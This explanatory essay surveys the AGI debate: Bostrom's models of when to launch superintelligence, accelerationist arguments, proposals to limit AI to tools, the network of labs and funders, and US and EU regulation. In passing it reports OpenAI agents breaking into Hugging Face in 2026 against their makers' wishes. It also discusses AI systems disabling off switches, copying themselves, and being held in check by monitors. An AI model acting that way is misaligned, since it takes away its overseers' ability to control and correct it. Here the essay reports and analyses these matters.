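The left side is the share of people who survive both the year of waiting and the launch. The right side is the share who survive an immediate launch. If p0 is 10 percent, p1 has to be below about 9.34 percent, so the year must reduce the risk by about two thirds of a percentage point. Other assumptions give different thresholds:

| Assumption | Risk now (p0) | Risk after a year must be below (p1) |
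|---|---|---|
| AGI ends nearly all deaths | 1% | 0.27% |
| AGI ends nearly all deaths | 10% | 9.34% |
| AGI ends nearly all deaths | 50% | 49.63% |
| AGI prevents only one death in ten | 10% | 9.93% |
| 99 future people count for each person now alive | 10% | 9.99% |
| 2.5% of people die each year | 10% | 7.69% |

If people think the risk of catastrophe from AGI is small, they should wait only if waiting would cut that risk by a large proportion. If the risk is below 0.73 percent, even a perfect safety programme would prevent fewer expected deaths than would occur during a year's delay. If it is 10 percent or more, a modest proportional reduction is enough to justify waiting a year.

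If AGI would prevent few deaths, few people would die because of a delay, and almost any gain in safety would justify waiting. Almost any gain also justifies waiting if future generations count, because a delay harms them very little, while a catastrophe means they never live. In the row with 99 future people for each living person, the required improvement is already less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and that ratio is cautious by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*.

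The last row uses Bostrom's own death rate. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which gives a rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. The lower figure describes a single year in a fairly young world population, whose members will die at a higher rate as they age. A safety programme that reduces the risk by a tenth each year would cut a 10 percent risk to 9 percent in a year, which would justify a year's delay with the lower death rate but not with the higher one.

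#### Bostrom's models

Bostrom begins with a choice between building superintelligence at once and never building it. If it succeeds, he assumes, people will die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

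But a higher average is not always a better outcome. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 4 percent then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that on humanity's behalf. Bostrom acknowledges this problem, noting that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and some of his later models give less weight to each additional year.

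He then asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r, while people die at the rate m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, the bracket comes to 1.07, and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes results for many other cases:

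| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, people soon finish the safety work, and if it hardly improves at all, they gain little by waiting.

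These results depend heavily on what people value, so no single figure should be the basis for a policy. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once in the basic model. If people care 3 percent less about each later year, the best delay becomes 29.1 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once, and if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years.

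Bostrom doesn't ask anyone to judge AGI only by its effects on people alive today. He wrote at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. A critic there expects readers to forget such caveats and remember the paper's comparison of developing superintelligence to risky surgery.

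His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research will speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He would therefore hurry to that point, then pause for months or a few years before full release. An earlier pause might end before it did much good, or push the work towards the military and less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive when it ended. But his plan needs somebody who can stop at the most valuable moment, and he notes that the leading companies are only months apart.

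People also differ in what they stand to gain. In Bostrom's models, the old, the sick and the poor should want AGI sooner than the young and comfortable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is 58 and so stands to gain more than most from building it soon. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65. The surgery comparison leaves out these conflicting interests, because a patient consents to an operation for himself, while a company that launches a superintelligence takes the risk for everyone.

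### The accelerationists' case

Andreessen doesn't think AI poses a serious risk of extinction, so he doesn't weigh its benefits against one. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he describes a future in which every child has an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist has an AI collaborator. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it isn't alive, it has no goals and will not decide to kill anyone. He also complains that those who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis.

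He therefore argued that large companies should build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors, and that start-ups and open-source developers should be free to compete with them. He also argued that governments should use AI to defend against its misuse, and that the United States should make sure it stays ahead of China. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder".

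Andreessen and Bostrom both start from the fact that people die while they wait. But Bostrom weighs those deaths against the risk of catastrophe, while Andreessen puts that risk at zero. If p0 is zero in the calculation above, no delay could be worthwhile. Andreessen's case therefore depends on whether he is right about goals. A machine doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did things their makers had never wanted. His demand for testable predictions is fairer, but it applies equally to his own certainty that nothing will go wrong.

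Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a more ambitious doctrine. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users who chose the name as a retort to effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos", and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The founders start from an idea in thermodynamics, the physicist Jeremy England's suggestion that matter with an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. The founders see life, markets and technology as successive stages of this process, and conclude that people should help it along by making civilisation grow and use more energy. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life, so they wouldn't necessarily regret it if machines carried intelligence on without us.

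The physics can't support that conclusion. Even if matter does tend to dissipate energy, it doesn't follow that anybody should want more dissipation, since forest fires dissipate energy too. The doctrine also offers no reassurance to people who fear that machines will replace humanity, because under it either outcome is acceptable. Many who use the label probably just mean that growth is good and regulators obstruct it, a case Andreessen makes without appealing to thermodynamics.

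### Tools instead of AGI

Aguirre (2025) wants most of what Amodei promises, but without AGI. His *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks this combination makes machines uncontrollable and able to replace people. He would permit "Tool AI", which can be very strong in one or two of these respects but doesn't combine all three at a superhuman level. A program that designs drugs, for example, could far surpass any chemist without running a company or choosing its own projects.

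He proposes four measures to keep AI within these limits:

- Companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI, and governments would verify the figures.
- Governments would set hard caps on that computation, partly through security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would pay for any harm they caused, even without negligence, while makers of more limited systems would have legal protection.
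- The most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could develop them.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Aguirre doubts that safety work can make AGI acceptable. Keep The Future Human compares a trained model with a psychopath who knows exactly how other people expect him to behave and doesn't care. Aguirre argues that even a perfectly obedient AGI would leave some dangers in place. Safeguards can stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, but they don't stop a company from replacing all its workers or a government from watching all its citizens, because customers are allowed to do both.

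Aguirre's proposal also changes the delay calculation. If tools alone could prevent half of the deaths that AGI would, a year without AGI would result in the deaths of 0.365 percent of people instead of 0.73 percent. To justify the delay, the risk would have to fall only from 10 percent to 9.67 percent. Bostrom similarly says that if treatments for ageing were on the way without AGI, it could make sense to wait much longer, perhaps fifty years.

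The builders can reply that AI built as a tool won't remain one. A system that has to wait for a person's approval is slower than one that acts by itself, so companies and armies will want to drop the approval step. Aguirre describes this pressure himself, which is why he wants legal limits as well as different products. Bostrom worries that a worldwide regime strict enough to work might become permanent or drift towards totalitarianism, and that a weaker one would leave AI to countries that refused to join or cheated. Better hardware could eventually let dangerous models run on ordinary computers, where caps on large data centres would no longer help.

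These drawbacks are real, and how they compare with the danger depends mostly on how large one thinks the danger is. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster, would accept even a harsh regime to prevent it. Yet under Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is the best choice even if the risk is 95 percent and safety makes no progress, because a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, and people now can expect only 40 more. Anyone who also cares about humanity continuing will see this result as a reason to reject the model's way of counting.

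### Who would decide that AGI is safe, and how?

The promise to build AGI "once made safe" is not very distinctive. Aguirre says humanity may choose to build more autonomous systems after it has developed the science and institutions to do it safely. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with help from genetically enhanced geniuses. They might all accept the promise but disagree about whether the wait should last months or generations, and about who gets to decide when it ends.

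OpenAI said in its 2023 plan that projects like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) went further, saying that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them robustly. It also said the whole field might have to slow down as systems came close to improving themselves. But it didn't define "robustly" or say who would have the authority to decide whether a system met that standard. OpenAI wanted little additional regulation for models about as capable as current ones, and close cooperation with national governments if superintelligence arrived quickly.

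Scott Alexander distrusts such promises. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his Astral Codex Ten response to the 2023 plan, he compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to deal superbly with climate change later. Such a company might wait forever for final proof that the crisis has begun. OpenAI could answer this criticism by stating in advance what evidence would make it stop.

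Bostrom would leave AGI development to companies and let the host government halt more advanced models until they met safety standards. The decision to launch would then at least rest with a body that doesn't profit directly from it, though a government in a race with China would have its own reasons to approve.

How much risk is acceptable in building AGI depends on who is deciding. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more. Better safety methods could therefore backfire. Suppose a company will launch at any risk below 20 percent, but humanity as a whole would be wise to accept only 2 percent. A new method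 that reduces the risk from 30 to 15 percent would persuade the company to launch, exposing people to a 15 percent risk that they would otherwise have avoided.

A good judge would also need a good test of whether a system is safe. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 20 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent chance fails 10 percent of the time. The more dangerous system would pass three independent tests about 51 percent of the time, and the safer one about 73 percent. After three passes, someone who had started out thinking they were equally likely to have either system would be only about 59 percent confident that they had the safer one. Tests like these can catch a very dangerous system, but they can't show whether a year's work has reduced the risk from 10 percent to 9.34 percent.

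## Who are the academics, investors and entrepreneurs, and how did they come together?

Many of the people who argue about AGI knew one another long before ChatGPT. They went to the same conferences and took money from the same few donors, and some shared a house. People who feared AGI started or financed most of the companies now trying to build it.

### The Singularity Institute and DeepMind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then came to fear that a superintelligent machine would be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to make it friendly. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, that problem had become its main work. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research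 Institute in 2013.

The Singularity Institute's influence came largely from the Singularity Summit, a conference it ran from 2006, at first with Stanford University. Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, helped pay for it. The summits brought together optimists such as Kurzweil and people who dreaded the future he described, and gave both a chance to meet investors.

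Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the 2010 summit to meet Thiel, who became the first major investor in DeepMind, the company they were starting with Mustafa Suleyman. Tallinn and Musk also invested before Google bought the company in 2014. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and now opposes them, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the people "screaming about AGI doom" are largely responsible for the race to build it. Yudkowsky didn't intend that. But someone convinced that one machine could decide humanity's future may try to stop it, or to build it before anybody worse does.

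### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute helped make these worries respectable. Tegmark and Aguirre founded it in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and two others. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for researchers from universities and companies, and circulated an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it. Musk gave $10 million for research, and the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in the first round. The grants averaged less than $200,000, but few scientists had ever received money to work on the subject.

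A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of principles that Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Yann LeCun all signed, although DeepMind and OpenAI were already rivals. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, later became one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. The principles include cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Neither of these principles required anyone to stop developing AI, so people who now oppose one another could accept both.

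### OpenAI's founders and whom they feared

Four months after the Puerto Rico conference, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid like start-up employees. Musk answered the same evening that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court exhibits.

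Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. He testified in 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes an email in which Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind didn't welcome a competitor, and Altman wrote that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited.

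OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, although OpenAI says Musk had written that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". He contributed $38 million over the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

By 2017 the founders were negotiating over a new company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive. In September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, sent him and Altman an email written with Greg Brockman. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own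 decisions. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He left the board the next year, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft.

These emails are much more about who would control AGI than about whether anyone could. Altman also feared the technology itself, and had written on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But a founder who fears a rival's victory more than the technology has a reason to hurry rather than wait.

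Much of this correspondence is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) points out. Aguirre told Axios that nobody could believe love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he said. The emails partly support him, though the opposing lawyers chose which ones the jury saw. In court, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

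### Each laboratory as a reply to the last

When Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, his sister Daniela and several colleagues went with him. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything.

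| Company | Founded | What its founders said worried them | Some early backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | AI as the century's greatest risk (Legg) | Thiel, Tallinn |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google reaching AGI first | Musk |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Too little attention to safety as models grew | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz |
| xAI | 2023 | Rivals training AI to be "politically correct" instead of truthful | Musk |
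| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Commercial pressure to release products | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia |

Fear of AGI was thus a reason to found companies at least as often as a reason to oppose them. Each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor, a drawback that critics say Anthropic's "calculated bet" leaves out. Meta is an exception. LeCun built its AI laboratory from 2013 as an ordinary research department and never thought the technology would kill everyone.

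### The academics

Morozov put academics first in his list of the lobby's members. The three most prominent academics in the debate, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, have proposed quite different ways to make powerful AI safe.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He has suggested that governments make companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research. More recently he has argued that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts towards people, because a mother and baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admits he doesn't know how to do this technically.

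Bengio wants to avoid building agents until somebody can make them safe. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It could also supervise agents that companies build, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the probability was too high. The scheme depends on a good predictor not acquiring goals of its own, which nobody has shown at the scale the system would need.

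In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. If it acts without giving the owner a chance to switch it off, the expected gain is 2 points. If it gives the owner that chance, and the owner stops only the bad plans, the expected gain is 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, whereas instrumental convergence predicts that it would have a reason to disable it.

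The example also shows the idea's limits. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking its owner. And if the owner makes the wrong choice more than 40 percent of the time, the machine serves its owner better by acting alone. Russell and his colleagues worked out this kind of model several years before ChatGPT, and present training methods don't build that sort of uncertainty into a machine.

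"Lobby" is a poor word for these men. None of them runs a company that builds frontier models, and all three signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. They share only one part of what Morozov calls "A.G.I.-ism", the belief that very capable AI could do enormous good.

But they belong to the same network as the builders. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave more than $5 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It also helped to fund LawZero, as did Tallinn. Sutskever was Hinton's student. These ties are a reason to look at what each man proposes, and most of their proposals would slow the companies down.

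### The investors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. When the foundation announced the grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

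The foundation also gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute almost $10 million in 2019 and 2020. It helped fund both a company that builds AGI and an institute that now wants governments to forbid building it. Both grants made sense to someone who thought AI would be dangerous and didn't know which approach would help.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and two years later he signed a letter from his own institute asking Anthropic and its rivals to pause. An early investor may get some influence over a company's safety decisions, but he also gets richer if the company grows quickly, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether he is after influence or profit.

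Money from two cryptocurrency fortunes greatly expanded this side of the network. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million. The gift made the institute independent of the laboratories it criticises. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic and set up the FTX Future Fund to make grants. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

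Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, is the leading investor on the accelerationist side and became a major donor to the industry's super PACs. It has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral. It also backed Safe Superintelligence, whose founder takes the danger of extinction very seriously, though an investor can expect a company to be valuable without sharing its founder's fears.

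Investors in both wings own parts of AI laboratories, but they differ more clearly in what else they fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn finance safety research and groups that want stricter rules, neither of which earns them anything directly, while Andreessen Horowitz finances opposition to such rules.

### The entrepreneurs and the crisis of November 2023

The heads of the laboratories had mostly kept their quarrels private until OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The board's six directors governed a non-profit that controlled the business, which investors were about to value at $86 billion. Four of them voted him out: Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

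The 2026 trial revealed some of the background. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year and had set them out in a 52-page document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

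The dismissal lasted five days. Fortune (2026) quotes a text exchange in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". He asked several times to attend board meetings, and the directors refused. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, as the trial confirmed. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever said he regretted his part and voted to bring Altman back. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. McCauley had joined it in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit structure, according to Piedmont Exedra.

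The evidence is mixed on whether the affair was a battle between doomers and accelerationists, as many people believed. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not over product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever's testimony still suggests a link to views about AGI. A director who expects AGI to be the most powerful technology in history will want a chief executive he can trust, even if no current product alarms him.

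The causes of Altman's firing are less clear than its consequences. OpenAI's founders had designed the board to be able to overrule commercial interests, but when it tried to, the staff and the largest investor got its decision reversed. The staff had many reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty and an approaching sale of their shares. Accelerationists concluded that effective altruists were a threat to the industry. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits to the world. Several of the people most worried about safety left OpenAI over the following year, some for Anthropic.

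The two sides had already split in print before the November crisis. Andreessen published his case against the doomers five months earlier, in June 2023. After the crisis, each side also had a story about what the other would do with power.

### How AI safety became a field

The network needed researchers as well as founders and donors. Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA, and her colleagues studied how it recruited and trained them. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

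They illustrate the process with an imaginary student. She joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums, which persuade her to pursue a career reducing risks from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads the community's papers in the evenings. Eventually she notices that the same people have shaped both her life and what politicians and journalists think about AI.

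Ahmed told Hendrix that she began the work in 2022 because FTX's money was about to give a small, close-knit group much more influence. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to spend a term on research instead of teaching, and she thinks they often didn't ask what the donor believed. She had expected to explain why a community that might soon vanish had mattered, but it survived the fraud at FTX and grew. She also found forum posts that advised people to omit or play down a project's ties to effective altruism. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, said in the same interview that non-profits linked to the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

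Cancer researchers also have prizes, donors and careers advice, so none of this shows that the community is wrong about AI. The study is more useful for judging how much weight to give its members' agreement. If a minister hears the same warning from ten experts who learned it on the same forums and receive grants from the same foundation, she has not heard ten independent opinions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is more sympathetic to the community and makes a related point, that researchers who worked outside universities avoided some of academia's bad habits and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

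The community is also less uniform than its institutions suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, finds more division over important questions than outsiders might expect.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres make a much larger claim about this history. In a paper in the same issue of *First Monday*, they argue that a bundle of seven ideologies drives the quest for AGI. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for them:

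- transhumanism, the wish to improve human bodies and minds with technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence
- rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics

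*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The paper traces the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. The connection is real, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origin is weak evidence of what the people who hold it now believe.

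Torres's best argument, made to Hendrix, is that the profit motive explains nearly everything about an oil company but half or less about AI companies. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, whereas DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by people who already thought superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. OpenAI's founding emails from 2015 fit this quite well, since nobody had a product to sell and the founders wrote about the fate of the world. The 2017 email fits less neatly, because Brockman and Sutskever admitted in it that money had been guiding them too.

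Torres goes further, saying that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That is hard to establish. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of a "catastrophe" in which machines dominate people. Good described the intelligence explosion five years later. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, while working on translation. Without these ideologies, somebody would probably still have built large language models, though perhaps later and with less talk of AGI.

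The usual objection is that the label lumps opponents together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and Andreessen, who thinks that stopping it would kill people. Brennan was writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but gives the concept some credit. The two men share premises that most people don't: that human minds aren't special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have a lot in common. In Brennan's view, the mistake is to assume that everyone in the conversation believes in all seven ideologies. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

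Torres partly concedes this, saying that many employees of the laboratories reject these ideas or have never heard of them. But Torres argues that even the most extreme doomers want AGI eventually, because they hope it will make people immortal and let them travel to the stars. That is roughly true of Yudkowsky, but it is of little use to a legislator, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen would still ask for opposite laws.

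Torres also objects that much of this literature uses "humanity" to include whatever our descendants become, so our species could disappear without "human extinction" having taken place. Torres therefore calls the believers "pro-extinctionists" in the ordinary sense of the word. The charge is fair against some founders of effective accelerationism, who say they have no special loyalty to biological life, but it fits Musk badly. Torres counts him among the transhumanists, yet Musk testified that when Page said he would accept a world with AI and no people, Musk called the idea insane.

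## What has the lobby asked of governments, and what did it get?

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require companies like his to get a licence for their most powerful AI. By December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the leading companies had only a voluntary agreement with the White House. The accelerationists hadn't won their main request either, a federal law overriding state AI laws. Both wings of the lobby have had more success weakening or blocking rules than getting Congress to write them.

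### Licences and a new agency

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would make, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a certain capability and could revoke their licences. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, also supported a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not, because she wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

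Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also said companies should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on systems nobody had built yet and light rules on the products it was selling. That position makes sense to someone who thinks the danger lies in future systems, and it is also convenient for the company.

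Congress never created the agency. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release. That October President Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and to share their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, he said that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

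An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 introduced a much weaker form of testing, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days to check a new model for cybersecurity risks before they release it. OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Taking part is voluntary, whereas the agency Altman described in 2023 could have forbidden a project. The change of president explains some of the difference, since Trump had no interest in a licensing agency, but Altman's advice had also changed.

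### The world tour and the EU's AI Act

In May and June 2023 Altman visited cities on six continents and met leaders including Emmanuel Macron, Rishi Sunak and Narendra Modi. He asked in general terms for global cooperation on safety, but was much more specific about the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. In London on 24 May he said OpenAI would try to comply with the act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He objected that the draft might classify systems such as ChatGPT as "high-risk", which would impose strict requirements for documentation, data and human oversight. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the internal market, accused him of blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

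OpenAI had already made this complaint in private. In June 2023 TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. According to officials' notes of a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September 2022 the company sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses.

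There is a reasonable case for basing rules on how a model is used, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and only the second is dangerous enough to need strict rules. But a firm that buys access to a model can't inspect how the developer trained it, so a law that puts every duty on the customer makes it responsible for some faults it can't fix.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk and gave its makers a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI had got what it asked for. OpenAI said it had supplied the paper because policymakers requested it. The result matched OpenAI's request, but the documents can't show that OpenAI caused it, since Google and Microsoft had been lobbying for much the same thing. The final Act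 of 2024 still requires developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

### California's two bills

California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, came closer than Congress to the rules Altman had described. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

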